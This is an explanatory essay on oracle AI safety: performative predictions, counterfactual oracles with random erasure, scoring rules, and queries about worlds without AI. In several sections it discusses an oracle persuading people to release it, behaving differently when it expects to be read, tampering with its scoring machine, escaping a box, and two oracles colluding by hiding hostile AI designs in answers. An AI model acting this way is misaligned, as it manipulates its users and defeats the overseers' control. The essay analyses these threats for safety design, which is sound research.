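# Can an oracle be asked what would happen in a world without AI?

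## Oracles and the questions meant to remove their influence

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People read its answers and decide what to do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat this design as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous AI, but note that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers. One group of remedies changes the question. Instead of asking what will happen, the user asks what would happen if nobody read the answer, if the oracle did not exist, or if there were no powerful AI at all. Some of these questions may not have an answer.

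### How an answer can change its own outcome

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle that forecasts a share price and that investors trust. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and the price goes up, and if it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price goes down. Either forecast turns out accurate once it is public, so even complete knowledge of the company's sales and debts would not determine which one the oracle should give.

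A performative prediction is one that affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to "performative utterance", the philosophers' term for speech that performs an act, such as making a promise. Performative predictions can make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies, while a forecast that a patient will soon return to hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

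The worry is much older than AI. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 doubted that anyone could correctly predict social events in public. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied with proofs that a correct public prediction can exist. The larger problem is that there may be several correct predictions.

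A prediction that comes true once it has become public is called a fixed point. For probabilities the definition is exact. Let p be the announced probability of an event and f(p) the probability of that event after the announcement. Then p is a fixed point if f(p) = p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to empty their accounts at a certain bank. Readers react to the forecast according to this formula:

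f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper prints a 30% chance of a bank run, the probability becomes 24.6%, so the forecast is wrong. If it prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the forecast is exactly right, so the question has three honest answers, which imply very different risks for the bank. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that other questions may have no honest answer. For example, a yes-or-no forecast of a shortage is false either way if shops prevent the shortage by stocking up exactly when they read "yes".

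Suppose that developers score the bank predictor on accuracy, with a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). At a fixed point the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast, 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast. The middle forecast gets the largest penalty, even though all three match the probabilities they produce, and the score does not favor a bank that probably survives over one that probably fails. Forecasting a certain run scores better than any of the three. If the newspaper prints that forecast, the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty drops to 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can reach. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

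A predictor that picks its forecasts by expected score has an incentive to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) find this alarming in general, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The public can't be relied on to resist a bad forecast either. Even if every shareholder would prefer the share price to rise, each one who hears that it will fall does better by selling.

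A real predictor might not behave like this. Training on historical data gives it no examples in which its own forecast changed the outcome, so, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, training neither rewards nor discourages attention to that influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. For example, a model might search through candidate forecasts and compare their expected scores, or competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts come true, whatever the reason. These possibilities don't show that current systems behave this way.

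There is experimental evidence that people adapt their behavior to match an AI's predictions. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a game in which they could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The system was fake, and its prediction was "both boxes" in every round for some players and "only Box B" in every round for the rest. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, because people adapted. The rise came from players for whom the prediction was "both boxes". Box B was empty for them every time, so they also had a financial reason to take both. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still just as relevant to share prices, where a forecast also influences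 people by changing which actions are profitable.

### Three questions about a different world

The unread-answer query is meant to remove the effect of the oracle's answer from its forecast by asking what would happen if nobody saw that answer. Investors would then have no forecast to react to, and the oracle would not have to choose between predicting a rise and predicting a fall. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the original version, in which the developers actually hide an occasional answer and score only the hidden ones.

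Heitzig objects that the user of such an oracle is never in the situation the question describes, because anyone who reads the reply knows that "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Any one of three forecasts, 10%, 80% or 90%, would come true once she and her investors had read it. With no forecast, the chance is 40%, but reading a forecast of 40% would discourage them enough to lower it to about 31%. Heitzig concludes that the 40% answer describes the wrong world, which is correct if the founder wants to know her prospects after reading it. But 40% is still the answer to the question as worded, and it is useful as a baseline as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast.

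The no-oracle query asks what happens if this oracle had never been built or run. It removes more of the oracle's influence than hiding the output does, because people can react to an oracle without seeing its output. In another of Naito and Shirado's studies, players chose before they learned the prediction. When they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, 41 of 100 gave up the guaranteed dollar and took only Box B. When a random wheel decided what was in the box, 26 of 100 did. This effect occurred even though the prediction was hidden, so only a question that removes the predictor would eliminate it. But Rubi and Johannes note that people in the imagined world would want to build another oracle and ask it the same question.

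In the AI-free query, the user asks what would happen if no powerful AI existed. This removes the original oracle, its replacement, and every other AI system whose forecasts might affect the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking a predictive model for the work that human researchers would produce in a world without AI, with AI safety research as their main example. The user then wants the research itself, not a corrected forecast, and wants the model to predict careful human authors rather than another AI whose writing might be unsafe to read. The query is of limited help with questions about AI, though. Rubi and Johannes think it might still yield useful research on aligning AI with human aims, but not good policies for delaying human-level AI.

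Such queries are part of a current research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., February 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions but pursues no goals. One safeguard is to ask it questions that assume its output has no influence on reality, for example because someone deletes the output immediately. The imagined situation does not have to be real as long as it is consistent.

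### "If it is" and "if it were"

All three queries are counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would be the case if something, usually something false, were true. Philosophers often explain these conditionals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The "if" part of a conditional, called the antecedent, can be true in many worlds. "If this oracle had never existed" is true in an enormous number of them, including some that differ from ours by one missing machine and others where nobody ever discovered electricity. Evaluating the conditional requires considering some of these worlds and ignoring the rest, and theories of counterfactuals differ mainly in which worlds they consider.

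Counterfactuals differ from indicative conditionals, which are about what is in fact the case. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams, concerns the murder of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, since somebody killed him. Change the verbs and the sentence becomes doubtful: "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To believe that, one needs to believe in a second gunman or a conspiracy. (Adams's own pair from 1970 was slightly different, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*. It was about whether Kennedy would be, or is, alive today, and Adams called the sentences justified and unjustified, because he did not think conditionals could be true or false.)

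The same switch between indicative and counterfactual changes the AI-free query. If there *is* no powerful AI, then a great many companies and newspapers are lying. Anyone should accept this, because in an indicative conditional we keep the evidence we have and look for another explanation of it. But if there *were* no powerful AI, companies and newspapers would not be lying about it. Someone who wants to know what human researchers would have achieved unaided is asking the counterfactual question. A predictor that treats the absence of powerful AI as surprising news about the actual world will answer the indicative question instead, and may imagine researchers living in a world where companies and newspapers are lying about AI.

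### When such a question is well posed

A question of this kind is well posed if its antecedent names a definite change, it has a single answer or probability distribution, and some possible observation would make one answer more credible than another. The answer doesn't have to be certain. For example, a range of prices may be the best anyone can give for what the share would have cost without the forecast, and that is fine as long as the same evidence doesn't support several different ranges equally well.

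A question can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the trusted oracle is asked what the share price will be once investors have read its reply, the antecedent is clear and there is plenty of evidence about how investors behave, but there are several correct answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a safety problem, because a system with several equally correct answers can steer events by choosing among them. Sometimes a more specific question solves the problem. For example, a public forecast of Covid-19 cases changes how careful people are, and so changes the number of cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) works through a simplified version in which the forecaster instead states what will happen with precautions and what will happen without them. The forecast can still affect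 which option people choose, but not what follows from either choice, so there is a single correct answer.

A question can also have a unique answer only because of an arbitrary rule. Suppose the antecedent is definite but contradicts everything the system has learned. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so the laws of probability allow any number. If a designer adds a rule that the system reports 50% in all such cases, the question has exactly one answer, but no observation could change it.

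Evidence bears on the AI-free query, since libraries are full of what people wrote before powerful AI existed. Its weakness is instead that the antecedent, a world without AI, is hard to define. Rubi and Johannes point out that plenty of ordinary software makes predictions, some of which have fulfilled themselves, and that capability is a matter of degree with no natural cutoff. Even with an agreed cutoff, somebody has to specify when the absence of AI begins and why. A world whose governments banned AI research in 2015 has different laboratories, and different people in them, from a world where nobody ever worked out how to make fast chips.

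The unread-answer query starts with a large advantage over this because its antecedent is small and people can make it true. They can hide an answer and wait to see what happens.

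## Predicting as if nobody reads the answer

If the operators hid every answer, the oracle couldn't influence anyone, but it would also be useless. So Armstrong and O'Rourke hide only an occasional answer, chosen at random, in a design they call the counterfactual oracle.

The assumptions about the system are deliberately pessimistic. It is arbitrarily intelligent and picks whichever output brings the most reward. At least one possible output would persuade people to release it, and being released would bring the highest reward. An ordinary oracle built on such a system would give the persuasive output whatever the question. The design has to get correct answers from the same system.

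### How random erasure works

Suppose someone asks the oracle what a share will cost in three months. The oracle commits to an answer, and then a random device makes a draw. Most of the time, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before anybody reads the answer. With some small probability, an erasure event happens instead, and nobody ever sees the answer. It goes to an automated system, which waits three months, looks up the price in a source the developers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

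The persuasive output now gets no reward. By the time people can read it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, and in an erasure there is nobody to persuade. Accurate answers do get a reward in an erasure. Since the oracle has to commit to its answer before the draw, it can't save its accurate answers for erasures, so readers get them too.

This only works if the answer has no effect on the draw that decides whether it is erased. Suppose the oracle is penalized for squared error when its answer is erased and scores zero when its answer is published. Zero is also the best score it can get in an erasure, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best to avoid erasures.

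### Why the best answer ignores its readers

The automated system needs a score that is highest, on average, for an honest answer. Let F be the quantity in question and o the oracle's answer. A proper scoring rule is a formula S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o equals the expectation of F. One can build such a rule from any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

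Let m be the expectation of F. The expected score is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph of g at o. The graph of g curves upwards, so it lies above this tangent everywhere except at o. The expected score is therefore g(m) when o = m, and lower for any other answer.

With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which is the usual squared-error penalty plus F². The added term is harmless in an erasure, because an answer that nobody reads can't change F. If people did read the answer, the F² term would reward the oracle for driving the share price up.

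Developers train current AI forecasters with rules of this kind. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the squared-error penalty to train agents on questions about events that have yet to happen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that all strictly proper rules, which have only one best answer, favor the same forecast in the end. The choice of rule can still affect how well a model learns. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), squared error alone gave a model little guidance on hard questions where its confidence was low, and adding a plain reward for correct answers produced better forecasts.

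The counterfactual oracle's full reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

where P(E) is the probability of an erasure and the other factor is the average score among erasures. P(E) is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest average score among erasures. Because S is proper, that answer is E(F|E), the expectation of F given that an erasure happens. (The E before the bracket stands for "expectation" and the E after the bar for "erasure".) Making erasures ten times rarer shrinks the expected reward but leaves the best answer where it was.

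There would still be a circle if E(F|E) itself depended on o, in the way that the chance of a bank run depended on the newspaper's forecast. But in an erasure nobody is there to react, so E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) for every o. With the squared-error penalty, the expected loss in an erasure is

Var(F|E) + (E(F|E) − o)²

The variance, Var(F|E), measures how unpredictable the price is. A predictor with readers could reduce its loss by making events more predictable. Here the answer has no effect on the variance, so the only way to reduce the loss is to move o closer to E(F|E).

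The method also works for questions that don't ask for a number. Suppose the user wants to know which of three companies will win a contract, and how likely that company is to win. With g(o) = o², an oracle that names a company and correctly states its chance p of winning earns p² on average. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the favorite earns 0.25 and naming the others earns 0.09 or 0.04, so the oracle does best by naming the favorite and stating its true chance.

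### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem in which the oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input is which company the question is about, and it learns only from erasures.

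With training, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For example, company 20's profit is 6 if nobody reads the forecast, so a fully trained oracle forecasts 6. If people read that forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast o would come true only if o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives a fixed point of 10.5.

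An oracle that learned from published forecasts would end up at that fixed point. Suppose it starts at 6 and the developers keep retraining it to match the latest published result. Its forecasts would rise to 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and approach 10.5. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, shows that such retraining converges on a fixed point as long as the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. The experiment meets this condition because each extra unit of forecast adds only 0.6 units of profit.

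The forecast of 6, like the founder's baseline of 40%, is correct for the question as worded, but the accounts will show a different number once everyone has read the forecast.

### Why the question has a definite answer

The unread-answer query passes all three tests for a well-posed question. It supposes a definite change, which is that a random device hides the oracle's answer. It has a single answer, E(F|E), the expected value of F given that erasure. The outcomes of past erasures provide evidence for that value.

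E(F|E) is an ordinary conditional expectation, like the average medical bill among smokers, even though the design is called "counterfactual". Erasures really happen, so P(E) is above zero and we can divide by it, as the definition of conditional probability requires. Merely telling a system to assume that its output has no influence could lead back to zero divided by zero, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns. When one answer in a thousand is actually erased, the assumption is unusual but contradicts nothing the system has learned.

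A user who reads an answer knows that no erasure happened this time, so for her the answer is about what would have happened if the draw had gone the other way. She doesn't need a theory of possible worlds to read it that way, because the draw was random. Occasions with an erasure don't differ systematically from occasions without one, except in the erasure and its effects, much as patients who get a placebo in a drug trial don't differ systematically from those who get the drug. The average outcome among erasures is therefore also a good estimate of what would have happened on her occasion if there had been an erasure.

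Medicine has a version of the same idea. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes high-risk patients look safe in the data used to update the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that part of the population should receive no care guided by the score, so that developers can update it on those people's outcomes. The paper applies this method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without the score's benefits, and much of the paper is about choosing the best size.

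Erasures also restrict what people can ask, because the scoring system needs an outcome to score. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is only informative if somebody tests the treatment when there is an erasure. In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, and his announcement, *Contest*, shows how to arrange such a test. Suppose a funder is choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it predicts would beat the others most consistently.

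### What an erasure leaves in place

In an erasure, the oracle still exists, somebody has asked it a question, and people expected an answer that never came. Investors who normally get a forecast every Monday might put off trading or take the silence as bad news. The second reaction would be a mistake if the draw is random, but E(F|E) includes the effects of such mistakes. So it is the wrong estimate of how the market would behave if the oracle had never existed. The question of what happens after an erasure is still well posed, and users can make the prediction more useful by announcing beforehand what they will do if no answer comes.

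Even when an answer is erased, the oracle's earlier answers still affect the world. If investors read last quarter's forecast for company 20 and put money in, that money is still there this quarter, so E(F|E) depends on last quarter's answer, though not on today's. This is dangerous if the oracle chooses answers to improve its future scores, because it could publish something today that makes next quarter's question easier. The reward for each answer should therefore depend only on that answer's own outcome.

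Not every training method ensures this. A commenter on the forum LessWrong described one that scrambles a model whenever it fails and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This method would tend to keep models that arrange their own future successes if it ran for long enough. The commenter later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current example. Others thought training might still produce a model that optimizes for later questions, because such models could be easier to find.

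Later answers cause a more mundane problem. People asked the question because they wanted to know the answer, and after an erasure they still want to know. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to ask again, perhaps in different words. The scoring system then records an outcome that the oracle did influence. Suppose that this happens after half of the erasures for company 20, and that the oracle gives the same forecast the second time. Training pulls the forecast towards the average recorded profit, so it settles where

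o = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

which is about 7.29. That is neither the profit without a forecast nor the fixed point, and it doesn't answer any question that an investor would ask. If people ask again after only one erasure in ten, the forecast settles at about 6.19, so a little indiscipline does only a little damage.

To prevent it, *Contest* requires that the oracle get no further questions until it has received its reward. This causes no delay after a published answer, because the reward is zero and comes at once, but an erasure could mean three months without predictions of the share price. Asking a different oracle in the meantime would spoil the result in the same way.

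Erasures also supply very little training data. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 5,120 forecasting questions and cut its squared error by 27% on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If one answer in a hundred were erased, collecting that many erasures would take 512,000 questions. Matching the roughly 50,000 training examples in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* would take about five million. Developers could get by with fewer erasures if they trained the oracle on historical data first and used erasures only to correct it. They could also skip the learning step after a published answer instead of recording a reward of zero. The zeros favor no answer over any other, but they add noise, and under a squared-error penalty a zero would mark every published forecast as perfect.

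### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

The design doesn't need a reward. Armstrong later described a version for a sequence predictor, a system that receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. After an erasure, a special marker goes into the record. The system always makes the prediction that would be best if the marker came next, and it learns from earlier erasures what usually follows the marker. As before, this works only if, once the marker is there, the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on what the system predicted.

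This version can also estimate how much a forecast would change its own outcome. The user runs the predictor with and without the marker and compares the results. For company 20, the prediction with the marker is 6. Without it, a predictor that correctly accounts for its readers gives 10.5. The difference of 4.5 is a warning that the forecast is largely self-fulfilling.

Wei Dai took the simplification further in the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In supervised learning, developers give a model examples along with the correct answers, called labels, and adjust it to reduce its error. Dai treats an erasure as the random selection of one question as a training example. The model keeps learning while it is in use, and its answer must not influence the label. People may see the question while they produce the label,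 as long as they don't see the model's answer.

Many current forecasters satisfy the condition on labels without any erasures. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on events that had already happened, and used a separate model, which never saw the forecasts, to establish the outcomes. Since the outcomes came first, no forecast could affect them. Such projects do have to keep information about the outcomes from leaking to the forecaster, and the mathematical analysis in *AlphaBet* (2026) assumes that none leaks. But erasures, unlike historical data, can show what happens when a world that has come to rely on the model's forecasts doesn't get one, because erasures happen while the model is in use.

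Dai originally argued that a model couldn't cheat a scoring system that only measures the distance between a stored answer and a label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scoring system is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making it impossible to hack is as hard as building a box that a superintelligent system can't escape from, and the design was supposed to avoid relying on such a box.

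Dai largely accepted the point. Suppose one model minimizes its real error and another minimizes the error the machine records. They behave identically until they get a chance to tamper with the machine, so developers can't tell from good scores which one they have. Even a model that minimizes its real error might do so by changing the outcome, if it escaped its box. Developers would need a model that minimizes its error while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome, and Dai thought training would have to converge on "a rather unnatural kind of agent". The derivation of E(F|E) is still valid, but it applies to a system that maximizes the intended reward and can't touch the machine that calculates it.

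Accurate scoring can also be dangerous when the answer is a long text. One entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested that users promise to respond to an erasure by waiting a week and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. The entrant also noted that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself, and a perfectly accurate oracle would deliver it to readers in the present. Shorter waits make this less likely, as does a rule against using other oracles during the wait, since messages could otherwise pass back through a chain of oracles from much further in the future. A hostile author could also convey much less through a share price forecast than through a long text.

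### Models that expect to be read

If only one answer in a hundred is erased, a capable model can infer that people will probably read its answer. It might then give honest forecasts when the answer will be erased and something else when people will read it.

This is a serious worry for a model trained only on historical data, where its own forecasts never changed an outcome. A model that predicts what will really happen and a model that predicts what would happen without its forecast would both have learned to predict 6 for company 20, so training doesn't favor either. Once people start reading the forecasts, the two models will give different answers. Treutlein and Hudson show that a model that only tries to match its forecast to its beliefs, when those beliefs take account of the forecast, can settle only at a fixed point, which here is 10.5.

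Random erasures do distinguish between these models. A model that forecasts 10.5 gets a penalty of 20.25 in every erasure, because the profit is then 6. The model that forecasts 6 gets no penalty, even though it too could predict that people will probably read its forecast.

A model could still try to behave differently in erasures if it could recognize them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answers this in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The draw comes after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the draw, nothing it can observe separates the training examples from the rest, so a model that behaves well on the training examples must behave well on the others too. This is a good reply for typical behavior, but it depends on the order of events. If the operators made the draw first and a trace of the result reached the model, the guarantee would no longer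 hold.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare behavior. A model could give one manipulative answer, on one important question, after years of honest ones, without being able to recognize erasures. With an erasure rate of one in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that people will read that answer. Raising the rate to one in two would still leave a 50% chance, and the operators would have to throw away half of the oracle's answers.

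## Other predictors and the case for imagining a world without AI

Erasures hide one oracle's answers, but the world may contain many capable AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this makes hiding the answers insufficient, and their argument leads from the unread-answer query to the AI-free query:

1. An oracle that takes account of its own influence may use its answers to steer events, so it should predict a world where its answer has no influence.
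2. Hiding the answer from people doesn't stop other AI systems from predicting it, and people may act on those systems' output.
3. Similar AI systems may give similar answers. An oracle could then treat its own hidden answer as a guide to answers that people do read.
4. Taking one oracle out of the imagined world leaves the other systems in place, so only a world with no powerful AI removes every route.

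Suppose an investment bank has its own forecasting system, which makes a forecast before the draw that determines whether the oracle's answer is erased. Since erasures are rare, the system predicts that investors will read the answer. It also predicts the likely answer and how investors will react, and the bank trades on that forecast. If the answer is then erased, nobody reads it, but the bank's trades have already moved the price.

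Hubinger and colleagues raise the problem of similar answers when they consider asking only about dates before the oracle existed. The oracle's answer can't affect the past. But if a similar model was already running at the time, the oracle might predict that both would answer alike, and choose an answer that would be self-fulfilling for both.

### Two oracles and one question

A second oracle can make the unread-answer query return the wrong number even if neither system tries to influence anything. Suppose two firms each run an oracle with erasures and ask it about company 20, whose profit F is 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read a forecast of o. Let E1 be an erasure of Oracle 1's answer and E2 an erasure of Oracle 2's. Oracle 1 is trained on its own erasures, so it learns to report E(F|E1). But during most of those erasures, people are reading Oracle 2's forecast.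 As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the user wants E(F|E1, E2), the expected profit when nobody reads either answer. An operator can avoid consulting a second oracle after an erasure, but can't stop a rival firm from consulting its own.

If each oracle has independent 1% erasures and both learn in the same way, their forecasts settle where

o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

which is about 10.39. E(F|E1, E2) is still 6. Each oracle has learned only from occasions when nobody read its own forecast, yet together they have ended up close to the fixed point of 10.5. Rubi and Johannes describe the same process for two AI companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle builds on the other's forecast until they reach a fixed point. This matters only when people's reactions affect the outcome. For tomorrow's rainfall, E(F|E1) and E(F|E1, E2) are equal.

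The no-oracle query goes wrong in a different way, since its answer is unique for a given number of oracles but changes with that number. With two oracles, Oracle 1 has to predict a world that contains only Oracle 2. In that world, Oracle 2 predicts a world with no oracles and forecasts 6. People read this forecast, so Oracle 1's answer is 7.8. With three oracles the answer is 8.88, and with twelve it is 10.48.

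The obvious fix is to learn only from occasions when every oracle's answer is erased, but these become extremely rare as the number of oracles grows. If each oracle independently has a 1% chance of erasure, two erasures coincide once in 10,000 questions. Collecting 5,120 examples, as many as Turtel and colleagues used to train their forecaster, would take about 51 million questions. Twelve erasures coincide once in 10^24 questions, so even at a billion questions a second, a single example would take about 32 million years. The operators could erase answers more often, but for twelve independent erasures to coincide 1% of the time, each operator would have to erase 68% of its answers.

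A shared random draw requires far fewer erasures. If one public draw decides for all twelve oracles, they all have an erasure together 1% of the time, and each learns to forecast 6. This also removes an incentive to collude. In the LessWrong post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, two oracles trade without communicating. Each hides in its answer a design for a hostile AI that would reward the other oracle. The trade works only when one oracle has an erasure and people read the other's answer, which never happens with a shared draw. But a commenter notes that the oracles would have to be sure that the draw covers everyone. An oracle that suspects another exists outside the scheme still has some incentive to trade.

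The scheme would also need every firm and government with a capable system to cooperate, including hedge funds that never publish their forecasts. For a three-month price forecast, all of them would have to stay silent for three months, and investors would react to the silence. A shared draw also can't stop a system outside the scheme from guessing the hidden answers.

### How accurate the other predictor must be

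Newcomb's problem, of which Naito and Shirado's game was a small-stakes version, shows how accurate such a guess would have to be. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), Box A holds $1,000, and Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Let a be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. Players who take only Box B get 1,000,000a on average, and players who take both boxes get 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a). Taking only Box B has the higher average if a is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

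The threshold is this low because the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. Suppose that distorting an answer costs an oracle c points of its score, and that it gains g points if another system expects the distortion and acts on it. Distortion then pays if

a > 1/2 + c/(2g)

If c is 0.1 and g is 0.2, the other system must be right more than 75% of the time. If c is larger than g, even a perfect predictor isn't enough.

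A good track record doesn't show that a predictor meets this threshold. If an oracle has always been honest, a predictor that always expects honesty has been right every time. But it would expect honesty from a dishonest oracle too, so the oracle can't gain anything from it by distorting an answer. Whether a predictor meets the threshold depends on how much its expectation would change if the oracle's answer were different.

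For an oracle that learns only from erasures, the effect grows gradually, with no threshold. Suppose the bank publishes a guess at the hidden forecast for company 20, and investors treat the guess as the real forecast. If the bank always guesses 6, the profit in an erasure is 7.8 and the oracle learns to forecast 7.8. The bank has influenced the outcome, but the influence isn't circular, because the guess doesn't depend on the oracle's answer. If the guess moves half as far from 6 as the forecast does, the oracle settles at about 8.57. If the guess always matches the forecast, the oracle settles at 10.5.

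### Whether similar answers are linked

Current AI systems make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Progress may not make models more diverse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

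But correlated answers don't show that one answer depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum because they compute the same function. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one in Paris wouldn't change the color of the one in Tokyo. Two language models may share errors because they learned from the same websites. But if one of them distorted a forecast to influence the market, the other would do the same only if both went through much the same strategic reasoning, which is plausible for two copies of one model but much less so for models from different companies.

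People also have to act on the answers. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if the forecasters were getting closer to the truth anyway. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

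### If the program had given a different answer

The link is clearest for two copies of one deterministic program that run on separate computers, receive the same question and never communicate. Suppose both copies forecast 6 for company 20. Nobody reads Copy 1's forecast, investors read Copy 2's, and the profit is 7.8. If Copy 1 had forecast 10.5 because of a hardware fault, Copy 2 would still have forecast 6, and the profit would still have been 7.8. But if Copy 1 had forecast 10.5 because the program itself gave that answer to this question, Copy 2 would have forecast 10.5 too, and the profit would have been 10.5.

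Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. Under their functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of the function it computes, wherever that function runs. An oracle that followed this theory would take Copy 2's readers into account even when its own answer was certain to stay hidden.

A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. If that output is 6, the program can no more return 10.5 than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal anything but 7,336. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. But if each copy makes its own random draws, a different draw in Copy 1 doesn't change Copy 2's answer. To change both, we have to suppose that the program assigns different probabilities to its answers, which is impossible for the same reason.

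Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible. On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in all the nearest possible worlds where the antecedent is true. An impossible antecedent isn't true in any possible world, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Lewis accepted this result: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" If the program can't return 10.5, then it's true on this account that the profit would be 10.5 if it did, and also true that the profit would be zero.

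Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* gives the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." It sounds false, although squaring the circle is impossible. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks it is true, and that we reject it because we rely on the rule of thumb that one supposition can't lead to two incompatible results. That rule works only for possible suppositions. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, counterpossible reasoning is a common argument for accepting impossible worlds alongside possible ones. A counterpossible can then be false, because its consequence can fail in the nearest impossible world.

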